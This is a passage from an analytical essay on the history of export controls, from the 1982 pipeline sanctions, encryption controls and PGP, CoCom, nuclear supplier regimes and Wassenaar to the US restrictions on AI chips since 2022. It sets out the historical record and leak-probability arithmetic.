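The American pipeline sanctions of 1982 failed much faster. After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The main target was a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and European companies already had contracts to help build it. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms making equipment under American licences.

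By early August the French and British governments had ordered companies to ignore the ban, and Italy and West Germany also backed their manufacturers. The United States penalised several of the companies that shipped equipment. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, less than five months after extending them. He cited a new understanding with the allies on trade with the Soviet bloc, though France denied being part of it.

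The allies had never agreed to the ban, so there was no coalition to break up. Each government wanted the gas and the jobs, and had reason to resist the ban regardless of what the others did. In Granovetter's terms, their thresholds were all 0, so they would all have defied it in the first round, and the order in which they announced their defiance made little difference. Their combined resistance made the ban hard to maintain, but one man's decision ended it.

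A cascade of departures should matter most in a coalition of many medium-sized suppliers, none of which can meet the target's demand alone or protect the others from punishment. But many technology controls depend on only a few suppliers. If one of three can supply everything the target wants, its departure ends the control even if the other two stay.

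## Goods that can be copied after a single leak

A control on a computer program, a drawing or a packet of seeds can fail with the first one that gets through, because the recipient can make more from it. Each smuggled machine adds only one to the target's stock and has to be replaced when it breaks, so a control on machines has to hold back a continuing stream of shipments.

Suppose a target wants 20 machines and smugglers try to bring them in one at a time. If officials stop 90 percent of the attempts, two machines arrive on average and the leakage rate is 10 percent. Now suppose each of the 20 attempts carries the same computer file, and officials stop them at the same rate. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, so the target has an 88 percent chance of getting the file, and can then make as many copies as it likes.

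Enforcement also can no longer raise the price, because anyone with a copy of a file can give it away for almost nothing. Once copies circulate in the target's country, stopping more at the border achieves very little. Until then the leakage rate is zero, so it doesn't show how close the control is to failing.

### The chance of at least one leak

Let p be the chance that one holder of the item leaks it in a given year. That holder keeps it safe for the year with probability 1 − p. If n holders leak independently of one another, they all keep it safe for t years with probability (1 − p)^(nt), so the chance of at least one leak is

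1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

The table uses an annual leak probability of 2 percent.

| Holders | Chance of a leak within 3 years | Chance of a leak within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 18% |
| 5 | 26% | 64% |
| 20 | 70% | 98% |

Cutting the number of holders from twenty to ten lowers the three-year chance of a leak from 70 to 45 percent. Halving each holder's annual risk has almost the same effect.

The formula fails when leaks are not independent. Each holder in the table has a 5.9 percent chance of leaking over three years. If all twenty use the same security software, and an attack succeeds against either all of them or none, the chance of at least one leak is also 5.9 percent. But a thief may instead try one holder after another until one leaks. The chance of at least one leak could then approach 100 percent, even if each holder's chance of leaking were still 5.9 percent.

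Analysts seldom know p, and uncertainty about it creates a similar problem. Suppose they think it equally likely that every holder is perfectly secure and that every holder has a 4 percent annual risk of a leak. The average risk is still 2 percent, but the chance of at least one leak among twenty holders over three years is 46 percent, compared with 70 percent if each holder's annual risk were known to be 2 percent.

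The formula also treats leaks as accidents or thefts. But if a holder wants to publish, p is close to 1, as the American government found when it tried to restrict encryption.

### The encryption controls and the release of PGP

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades after the Second World War, mostly armies and governments used it, and the United States licensed exports of encryption equipment as munitions. Knowledge of encryption became public in the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. In 1977 the government adopted a published cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), for its unclassified data.

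Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, recount that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to get legal control over cryptography research. Officials then turned to export licences to limit the spread of finished products. Americans often got the weaker export version too, because a typical computer company made more than half its sales abroad and didn't want the expense of two versions.

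In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, sent friends Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program, to post on the internet. Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, recalls asking for one posting to be labeled "US only". He thought the label controlled where the network would send the posting, but it was only advisory. Volunteers around the world offered to improve the program and by September 1992 had helped him release a second version, which ran on several kinds of computer and was available in about ten languages.

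American customs officials then took an interest. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that the Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years. Prosecutors dropped the case in early 1996 without giving a reason. A conviction might have deterred other programmers from doing the same, but it couldn't have removed the copies already in circulation.

### Key lengths and the machine that broke DES

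An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible key. A key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. From 1992 the government gave quick approval to certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. Diffie and Landau estimate that a 1992 personal computer could break such a key in about a month.

Neither side had much reason to like this limit. A month's secrecy is too short for business plans or personnel files, and even weak encryption could hamper the NSA if widely used, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to identify messages worth recording.

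The government also wanted a guaranteed way to read encrypted messages. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which used 80-bit keys, with copies held by federal agencies, but few buyers wanted it. In 1997 and 1998 the government allowed companies to export 56-bit DES products if they promised to develop a similar arrangement called "key recovery".

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, showed how little protection 56-bit encryption keys gave. It built a machine from an ordinary personal computer and a large array of custom chips. EFF (1999) put the cost at well under $250,000. In a contest run by the company RSA, the machine tested 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after 56 hours, according to EFF. The previous record was 39 days, using tens of thousands of computers.

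With some luck, the machine found the key after trying only about a quarter of the possible keys. The table shows how long a full search would take at the same speed.

| Key length | Time to try every key at 88 billion a second |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 7 years |
| 128 bits | About 10^20 years |

In January 1999 EFF's machine and a worldwide network of computers together found another DES key in under 23 hours. Cryptographers had known for years that someone could build such a machine, but officials had denied that it was practical. Customers could now see that the strongest product most American companies could offer them was breakable.

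In September 1998, two months after the demonstration, the government allowed most 56-bit exports without the key-recovery promise. By then, Diffie and Landau write, users around the world expected 128 bits. A longer key adds almost no work for its user, but each extra bit doubles the eavesdropper's work. If computers double in speed every 18 months, 16 more bits give 24 more years of protection. So no key length could satisfy both customers and the NSA for long.

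### Foreign products and industry pressure

By the late 1990s customers could buy encryption from many countries outside the United States. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, found 805 products from 35 countries, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. An industry group that opposed the controls paid for part of the survey, and a count of products doesn't show how many people bought them. A 1996 government study cited by Hoffman and colleagues found that American software still dominated world markets.

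Schneier (1999) complains in *International Cryptography* that US officials defended export controls by first denying that foreign encryption products existed and then, once surveys had found hundreds, calling them inferior. Hoffman and colleagues judged the foreign products comparable in average quality to American ones.

The German company Brokat shows how a control on encryption could cost American firms other business. It entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American web browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software, and encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. Kehl and colleagues report a 1998 projection that American losses would total $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. The range is so wide that the projection is better evidence of the industry's alarm than of its losses.

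### The court cases over source code

The United States regulated exports of source code, the readable text that is translated into a running program, differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department about exporting a textbook on cryptography and a disk containing source code printed in it. Officials let him export the book but classified the disk as a munition.

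The export controls' distinction between printed and electronic code added some labour, but a determined reader abroad could still type or scan the code from the page. According to COSIC's *EFF DES Cracker Source Code*, EFF published the software for its DES-cracking machine only on paper because the controls might have made internet publication a crime, and a Belgian research group began scanning it.

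Three plaintiffs argued that the controls violated the constitutional right to free speech. A judge dismissed the claims of one plaintiff, Karn, in 1996. Another, Daniel Bernstein, was a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption method he had developed as a student. An appeals court ruled for him in May 1999 by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Fletcher (1999) reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. She found that the rules gave officials unlimited discretion over publication and denied applicants any review by a court.

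In September the full court voted to rehear the case, and *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (Hug, 1999) withdrew the earlier ruling. The rehearing never took place because the government changed its regulations and persuaded the court to declare the case moot.

The third plaintiff, the law professor Peter Junger, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley*, Martin (2000) also held that free-speech protection covers source code, but sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new rules. So no appeals court decision striking down the controls took lasting effect. The cases mattered mainly as a threat, since a defeat in the Supreme Court could have been far worse for the government than changing its own regulations.

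### The liberalisation of January 2000

Congress also threatened the controls on encryption exports. In 1999 five House committees approved versions of a bill to loosen them. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes the versions' provisions as partly contradictory, however, and earlier bills had lacked the votes to override a veto. On 16 September, Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support, announced that the administration would change the rules itself, which let it decide the details.

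The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January, allowed American companies to sell encryption products with keys of any length to private customers abroad, usually after a technical review. Companies could also sell retail products to foreign governments, but other sales to governments still needed a licence. Programmers could publish most open source encryption code on the internet if they told the bureau where to find it. The embargoes on seven states, including Iran and North Korea, stayed in force.

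In June 2000 the European Union went further, ending its internal controls on encryption and freeing exports to close partners. The United States announced similar changes in July. The Bureau of Export Administration then removed the waiting period and the distinction between government and private customers for exports to EU members and eight other countries.

Diffie and Landau give other reasons for the reversal. The internet created demand for encryption, and foreign programmers could add it to open-source systems exported from the United States without it. European governments had learned of an American-led surveillance network that monitored commercial satellite traffic. The Pentagon wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, and American companies had little reason to make it secure if they couldn't export it. Because these pressures all came within a few years, nobody can say which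 was decisive.

### What eroded and what collapsed

The controls affected people abroad in different ways, so their failure needs more than one label.

| What the controls restricted | Loss of effect | Change in law |
|---|---|---|
| Free, strong email encryption for a skilled user | Collapse, from June 1991 to September 1992 | None until 2000 |
| Strong encryption in commercial products | Erosion as foreign suppliers multiplied | Relaxation in steps, then near-total repeal in 2000 |
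| Everyday use of encryption by most people | Small in the 1990s, then gradual | The same repeal |

PGP's spread counts as a collapse of the control if the NSA needed more than fifteen months to adjust to it, which seems likely for an agency with worldwide collection systems. But PGP removed the control's effect only for people who sought out such a program. Ten years after its release, Zimmermann wrote that it was still almost the only way anyone encrypted email. In 2000, Diffie and Landau thought that only a tiny share of the world's communications had any encryption.

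The repeal differed from Britain's late repeals of its machinery bans because in 2000 the controls were still keeping strong encryption out of many ordinary American products, and the government lifted most of that barrier in a single day. Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, says the restrictions "finally collapsed in 2000". This is roughly right about the law, despite years of smaller concessions beforehand, but the use of encryption spread over many years afterwards.

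Diffie and Landau judge that export controls on encryption succeeded for forty of their fifty years. For much of that time, however, few private customers wanted encryption, so the controls had little demand to restrain.

### Cinchona and the Ledger seeds

Plants can also make copies of themselves. Cinchona trees grow wild in the Andes, and their bark contains quinine, the main treatment for malaria until the mid-twentieth century. In the 1850s the Andean republics supplied nearly all the bark. Britain and the Netherlands wanted their own plantations in their tropical colonies.

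The republics' laws on exporting cinchona seeds and plants were patchier than the bans that popular accounts often describe. Bolivia's best-known measures gave companies a monopoly over trade in the bark, and it is uncertain whether Bolivian law forbade seed exports in 1865. In Peru, customs officers held up a British shipment of young trees in 1860 until the finance minister allowed it to leave. Ecuador banned exports of cinchona plants and seeds in 1861, after a British collector had already taken some out. Even without a ban, Europeans had to find the right trees in remote forests, with the help of local people who had reason to protect the trade.

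In 1865 Charles Ledger, a British trader, obtained seeds of a cinchona variety unusually rich in quinine from Manuel Incra Mamani, a Bolivian bark collector who had worked for him for years. The British government declined to buy the seeds. The Dutch bought about a pound for their plantations in Java, and a British planter in India took most of the rest. By Ledger's account, Bolivian officials later arrested Mamani for collecting more seeds and beat him so badly that he died.

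The Dutch could not test the bark until the trees had grown, and chemists in Java did not confirm how much quinine it contained until the 1870s. Java became the leading supplier around the early 1890s, some 25 to 30 years after the Dutch obtained the seeds. By the 1930s, more than 60 years after obtaining them, it produced roughly nine-tenths of the world's quinine.

Andean exporters lost their markets sooner than this suggests. Planters in Ceylon, growing trees from the earlier British collections, flooded the market in the 1880s, and prices fell sharply. The loss took only a few years, so it would have felt like a collapse to a Colombian bark merchant who had ignored the plantations. But the seeds had left the Andes two decades earlier, and anyone who counted the young trees in Asia could have predicted the loss.

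### What slows a leak down

Much practical skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing and find it hard to write down. The Dutch had spent years raising cinchona trees that turned out to contain very little quinine. Even with Ledger's seeds, they had to learn to keep the trees from crossing with poorer species, choose the best ones and graft them onto hardier roots. India received seeds from the same collection but never became a comparable producer. A government that obtains centrifuge designs still has to learn to build and run the machines.

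People can learn more of the necessary skill from source code than from a seed, because other programmers can read, run and change the code. A retired NSA official told Zimmermann in 2004 that the agency had been particularly worried that many people would learn to write strong encryption software from PGP's code. Even so, PGP was not released until fifteen years after public-key cryptography was first published.

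How soon people can use a leaked good also depends on what else they need. PGP ran on computers its users already owned, so they could start at once. Java's planters needed land, laboratories and trees old enough to harvest, and someone who copies the weights of a large AI model needs enough chips to run it.

Even a free encryption program takes work to install, learn and fit into other systems. Its benefits also depend on how many other people use it. If 10 percent of email users have the program and people write to each other at random, both sender and recipient have it in only 1 percent of cases. If half of users have it, that rises to 25 percent. Early adopters therefore benefit little unless they belong to a group that adopts the program together.

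Buyers may also hesitate because they can't judge what they are getting. The 1996 government study found that customers couldn't tell how strong an encryption product was and sometimes chose foreign ones that only seemed stronger. *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* adds that users want products they can trust and won't pay more for encryption than the threat seems to justify. A leaked copy is even harder to trust, since someone may have altered it and the original maker is unlikely to help when it fails.

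These obstacles slow some users much more than others. A foreign ministry that wants to protect messages between fifty embassies can train fifty clerks and order them all to use the same program, whatever the public does. If the NSA was mainly concerned about such a ministry, PGP could defeat the control within months of the leak, but if it was mainly concerned about the bulk of the world's telephone calls and email, it had years to adjust.

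## Regimes that were repaired and regimes that survive in name

Officials can often restore a control on goods that the target has to keep buying, because they can still stop the next shipment, whereas nobody can recall a copied file. Most of the controls described so far ended in repeal or collapse, but a history of failures alone makes decline look more certain than it is. CoCom leaked for most of its 45 years, yet its members tightened it more than once. Governments built much of today's system of nuclear export controls in response to breaches. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, still meet every year, although any one of them can block the addition of new technologies to its list.

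### CoCom's longer lists and growing exceptions

CoCom had a staff of about 20 in an annex of the American embassy in Paris, where delegates met weekly in a basement room. *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (Lipson 1999) describes CoCom's three lists, which covered atomic energy, munitions, and industrial goods with both civilian and military uses. Members argued most about the industrial list.

According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), CoCom's export controls worked reasonably well in the 1960s because the members had settled on a narrow embargo. The paper gives three reasons why the controls later grew. Civilian technology was hard to separate from military technology. American presidents also used controls to punish the Soviet Union for unrelated acts, such as putting dissidents on trial. And members of Congress publicised embarrassing sales, so officials found it safer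 to control too much. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in shops.

Exceptions had meanwhile become routine. A member could ask to sell a listed item if it had lost its military importance or was unlikely to reach the Soviet armed forces. During the détente of the 1970s, when relations with Moscow improved, members made thousands of requests a year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings. The sale probably helped the Soviets improve their missile guidance. As the United States asked for more exceptions, the other members did too.

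The Soviet Union also stole Western technology on a large scale. The KGB set up a department for acquiring it in 1963 and had about a thousand officers on the task by the early 1980s. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the country's militarily significant Western technology.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended the relaxation of export controls. Marks, in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, recounts that President Carter stopped issuing licences for dual-use goods after evidence that looser controls had helped modernise Soviet forces. The United States then pressed its partners to tighten their controls.

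### The Toshiba and Kongsberg sales

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that CoCom banned. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter submarine propellers. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, the sales got past both countries' licensing offices because Norway's trade ministry recorded the equipment as spare parts for a civilian plant and Japan's recorded it as an older model not on the control lists. The suppliers kept adjusting the software at the Soviet site until 1984.

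Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests. Lind and Mastanduno report that it changed its mind after learning that French firms were already selling similar machines. The French government later defended those sales partly by saying that CoCom "did not work very well". This sequence closely fits Panke and Petersohn's account of how norms die, in which unpunished violations encourage more.

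The affair became a public scandal in the United States in 1987, and members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with hammers on the Capitol steps. A 1988 trade act banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. For the same period, it barred both companies and Toshiba Machine's parent, Toshiba, from American government contracts. It also let the attorney general sue foreign violators for the cost of restoring American military readiness. By one estimate that Marks cites, new equipment to track the quieter submarines could have cost $8 billion. Japan lengthened its prison terms for illegal exports and hired more licensing inspectors.

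The same act also loosened American controls by confining them more closely to technologies with military uses and limiting the president's power to impose controls that the allies had not agreed to. The repair therefore increased the penalties for breaching the control list while the list itself was shrinking. It is hard to say whether this reduced leakage, because the Soviet Union dissolved about three years later.

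Other large diversions led to no comparable response. Galeev and Sastry give two examples that directly helped Soviet missile and aerospace design: a ring that smuggled semiconductor equipment from 1977 to 1980, and a diversion of American VAX computers in 1983. They attribute the harsher treatment of Toshiba partly to American fears of Japanese industrial competition and partly to the openness of the sale, since most smugglers routed their goods through a third country.

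### An ending after the target had gone

In June 1990, as communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, CoCom's members dropped 30 of the 116 categories on the industrial list. A much shorter "core list" replaced the rest in September 1991, three months before the Soviet Union dissolved. In November 1993 the members agreed to close CoCom, and it closed on 31 March 1994.

According to Lipson, accounts differ on who started this. American diplomats traced it to a meeting between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin in April 1993, while one journalist wrote that Germany had demanded it. The American government had come to think the embargo was slowing Russia's conversion of arms factories to civilian work. Other members wanted the trade and felt that Washington dominated the committee.

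*What Kills International Organizations?*, a study of international organisations from 1815 to 2016, finds that outside shocks are a leading reason they end. CoCom fits this finding, but the loss of its enemy can't be the whole explanation. Lipson points out that NATO lost the same enemy and survived, and that CoCom had already begun to shift towards stopping the spread of weapons to other states.

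The members had hoped to have a successor ready when CoCom closed, but the Wassenaar Arrangement was not founded until July 1996. For more than two years, a period some called "NoCom", each government applied the old rules at its own discretion. Much of the delay was over whether to include Russia, which had contracts to sell Iran submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. The United States wanted to start without Russia, but European governments thought the arrangement would then be neither effective nor legitimate. Washington gave way in June 1995. Because the new body, like CoCom, decided by consensus, Russia gained a veto.

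### Did CoCom work?

CoCom failed if its aim was to keep the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal. It may have delayed Soviet military development, but the evidence for this is thin. The economist Philip Hanson concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on that development. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The estimate, as Lind and Mastanduno report it, doesn't show how much of the lead was due to the controls.

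The Pentagon later made another estimate from the Farewell papers, secret documents that a KGB officer had passed to the West. It calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years in the mid-1980s. If the lead fell from 11 years to 5, the midpoints of those ranges, Soviet engineers covered 16 years of progress in a decade.

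These figures are hard to reconcile. If the lead had declined steadily from 11 years to 5, it would have been about nine years in 1978, roughly twice the top of Mountain's range. The CIA's 1986 estimate of eight or nine years was well above the Pentagon's figure for the mid-1980s. The estimates probably measured different things, such as the best chip a laboratory could make, the chips in weapons, or factory output. The Pentagon was also arguing for tighter controls in the 1980s, so it had a reason to make past losses look large.

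Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet economy's weakness mattered more than CoCom. Soviet managers were rewarded for meeting production quotas, so they had little to gain from risking a new process. Managers at one chemical plant made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and the number of turns. Soviet organisations also competed for the same imports. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all trying to get the same IBM computer.

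*U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) adds that the technology gap persisted both after the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and after it tightened them ten years later. This is only weak evidence that the controls did little, because Soviet espionage expanded over the same period and a new machine can take years to affect a country's technology.

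When a country absorbs foreign technology poorly, each leaked machine is less useful to it, so blocking a machine achieves less. But a country that can't copy what it buys has to keep buying, which gives officials more chances to block a sale. Hanson found that importing Western chemical equipment left Soviet industry dependent on further imports. A leaky control could therefore still slow the Soviet Union, whereas a target that learned from each machine would soon have needed fewer imports.

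Marks says export controls were critical to the West's victory, but he also says that the communist states' self-imposed isolation from world trade had some of the same effect as CoCom's controls. On this evidence, CoCom probably delayed some Soviet military electronics by a few years at most, and much of the wider gap had domestic causes.

### India's test and the nuclear suppliers

The hardest step in building a nuclear weapon is making the plutonium or highly enriched uranium it needs, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water.

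The test showed suppliers which kind of sale had gone wrong. Seven of them, including the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the group published a list of nuclear goods that members would export only if the buyer let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their use.

The group then held no plenary meeting for 13 years. It revived in 1991, when inspectors in Iraq after the Gulf War uncovered a weapons programme that had relied partly on ordinary industrial equipment. In 1992 the members added a list of dual-use goods. They also agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to countries that accepted inspections at all their nuclear facilities. When CoCom closed, its atomic energy list passed to the group, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

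In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule on inspections. The United States had asked for the exemption because it wanted closer relations with India. In return, India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors, and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests.

Supporters of the exemption argued that India would keep its weapons in any case, and that inspectors would have access to more of its reactors than before. Critics objected that India, whose test had led to the group's founding, was getting nuclear trade without giving up its weapons, so other states might conclude they only had to wait. China soon agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, though it said an older agreement covered them. The exemption resembles CoCom's exceptions of the 1970s, when the leading member weakened a common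 rule for its own diplomatic reasons and made it harder to refuse others.

### The Khan network and the response to it

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the isotope needed for reactor fuel or weapons. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He took Urenco's centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them to build an enrichment plant. Khan and a network of private suppliers later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They had some parts made in countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, including Malaysia.

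In October 2003 American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Two months later the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to have export controls and to outlaw private trafficking in weapons of mass destruction. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also agreed that its members should control unlisted goods when they had reason to suspect a nuclear use.

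This repair came almost thirty years after Khan left the Netherlands, and nobody could take the designs back from Pakistan or Iran. But a centrifuge plant also needs thousands of precise parts, and officials could still try to block their supply. The stolen designs were also outdated. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that the earliest European centrifuges each produced at most one separative work unit (the standard measure of enrichment) a year, while the best in 2004 produced nearly 100.

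### Can states build centrifuges without help?

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or any material that export controls could stop. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on declassified American and British government studies. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, existing policies would not have stopped the historical programmes. Since centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect, Kemp thinks governments should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons.

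Other researchers start from the opposite view. Carnegie's *Parsing Hype* (2010), which summarises an event with the proliferation scholars Matthew Kroenig and David Albright, holds that states seeking nuclear weapons usually get help from other states, firms or smugglers. The former British diplomat Peter Jenkins was more sympathetic to Kemp. His *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* calls Kemp's article well researched, but notes that the American nuclear community has argued since 1945 about whether to control supply or demand, and that one article is unlikely to settle the question.

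Kemp and his opponents may both be right about the past. A state that could have built its own centrifuges may still have bought foreign ones to save time, so its purchases don't show that it needed help. One country's success also doesn't show that most others could do the same. Libya bought designs and parts from Khan's network and still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme, which suggests that some governments lack the engineers or the organisation even when suppliers provide the rest.

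The disagreement matters less if the aim is delay. If imported parts would save a state five years, blocking them delays it by five years, even if Kemp is right. But the state may then learn to make its own parts, and later export controls cannot remove that ability.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement since 2022

Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has vetoed several additions to the control lists of the 42-member Wassenaar Arrangement. It has also obstructed the admission of new members, according to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). The other members can't expel Russia, because it would have to vote for its own removal. Russia won't leave either, according to an analysis quoted in WorldECR (2024), because membership gives it status and the power to veto measures that would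 harm it.

The Wassenaar Arrangement still functions in part. According to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members meeting in December 2025 revised the control list entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. They also continued to exchange information on arms transfers, but Lind and Mastanduno report that Russia has used such exchanges to gather intelligence.

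In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, the political scientist Julia Gray (2018) sorted international economic organisations since 1950 into three groups. She classed about 52 percent as alive, meaning that they meet at least once a year and make some progress towards their goals. About 38 percent were "zombies", which keep their offices open and meet fairly regularly but achieve much less than their founders intended. The other 10 percent or so were dead, with no meetings or other activity.

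*Death of international organizations* finds a higher death rate, more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815, but it covers more kinds of organisation and a period that includes two world wars. Neither study reports how common zombies are among export control regimes.

Wassenaar is probably still alive by Gray's criteria, because it meets and updates its lists, but on the newest technologies it behaves more like a zombie. A later framework by Gray compares an organisation's meetings and activity with its own past record, and has a separate category for stagnation, which seems to describe Wassenaar better. Her explanation for zombies fits less well. She found that organisations stay active when they can attract good staff and give them freedom to act, but better staff in Vienna could not overcome a Russian veto.

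Members that want new controls have started adopting them separately. In September 2024 the United States restricted quantum computers and some chip-making equipment, and exempted exports to partners with equivalent rules. On 8 September 2025 the European Commission added quantum technology, chip-making equipment and advanced computing circuits to the European Union's own list, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that the Commission had not acted without international consensus since the invasion.

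*Dual-use and arms trade controls*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's review of 2025, confirms that a growing number of states adopted controls that Russia had blocked, and finds no significant effort to dismantle the existing regimes.

A control can still work when the regime is stagnant. If the main makers of a quantum computer part all restrict it, its absence from the Wassenaar list makes little difference to a buyer. But governments that act separately act on different dates, whereas CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once. Lind and Mastanduno describe how Chinese firms stockpiled chip-making machines after the United States had announced its controls but before its partners had announced theirs.

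### When a breach leads to repair

Four conditions seem to favour repair after a visible breach. The breach has to expose a fault that officials can correct, such as a false licence application or a missing entry on a list. A powerful government has to want the repair enough to pay for it or punish those responsible. The violator must be unable to block the change, and the target must still need something that suppliers can withhold.

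| Breach | Correctable fault | Powerful backer | Violator can block repair | Target still needs supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor and VAX smuggling, 1977–83 | Partly | No | No | Yes | No strong response |
| Toshiba and Kongsberg | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Heavier penalties |
| India's 1974 test | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| Iraq's programme, found in 1991 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Dual-use list |
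| Khan network | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Resolution 1540 |
| Russian vetoes since 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Repair outside the regime |

The clearest difference between the cases with a strong response and the one without is a powerful backer. This is also the hardest condition to judge in advance, because the United States tolerated the loss of VAX computers in the same decade that it punished Toshiba. Inferring the backer's will from the response is circular. Congress's anger at Japanese competition is better evidence, because it was visible before the Toshiba scandal.

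The right to veto mattered less in CoCom than it does in Wassenaar. Japan and Norway could have blocked changes to CoCom's common list, but the United States could punish their companies by closing its market to them. Russia can block changes to Wassenaar's list, and the other members have little left to threaten it with because it has already lost most of its trade with the West.

Six cases are too few to establish a general pattern, and because they were chosen with the results already known, they make the conditions look more reliable than they are. The last column of the table records new rules, which don't always reduce leakage. The suppliers' guidelines of 1978 tightened sales of reactors and fuel, but Pakistan kept buying centrifuge components in Europe because many of them weren't on any control list.

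Repairs usually came quickly once a breach became public. Congress acted about a year after the Toshiba scandal broke, the nuclear suppliers added their dual-use list about a year after the discoveries in Iraq, and the Security Council acted within three months of Khan's confession. Most of the delay came before disclosure. The Toshiba machines had been cutting propellers for several years by 1987, and Khan's network had been selling to Iran since the late 1980s.

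## Controls on AI chips since 2022

In four years the United States has tightened its controls on AI chips, loosened them and tightened them again. Chinese companies have obtained computing power by smuggling chips, renting them abroad, buying them under licence and making their own. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes the American aims as keeping a lead in advanced chips and AI, and slowing China's development of rival capabilities. Controls with those aims can succeed despite some leakage, as long as the lead stays large.

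### Four years of rules

After the October 2022 rules, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sold China chips designed to fall just below the performance threshold. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, the October 2023 rules stopped these sales. They also extended the licence requirement to countries in the Middle East and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports that the restricted H100 can be 3.3 to 6.7 times as fast as the H20. The H20 sold very well because it outperformed most chips that Chinese manufacturers could produce in volume and ran the Nvidia software that Chinese companies preferred.

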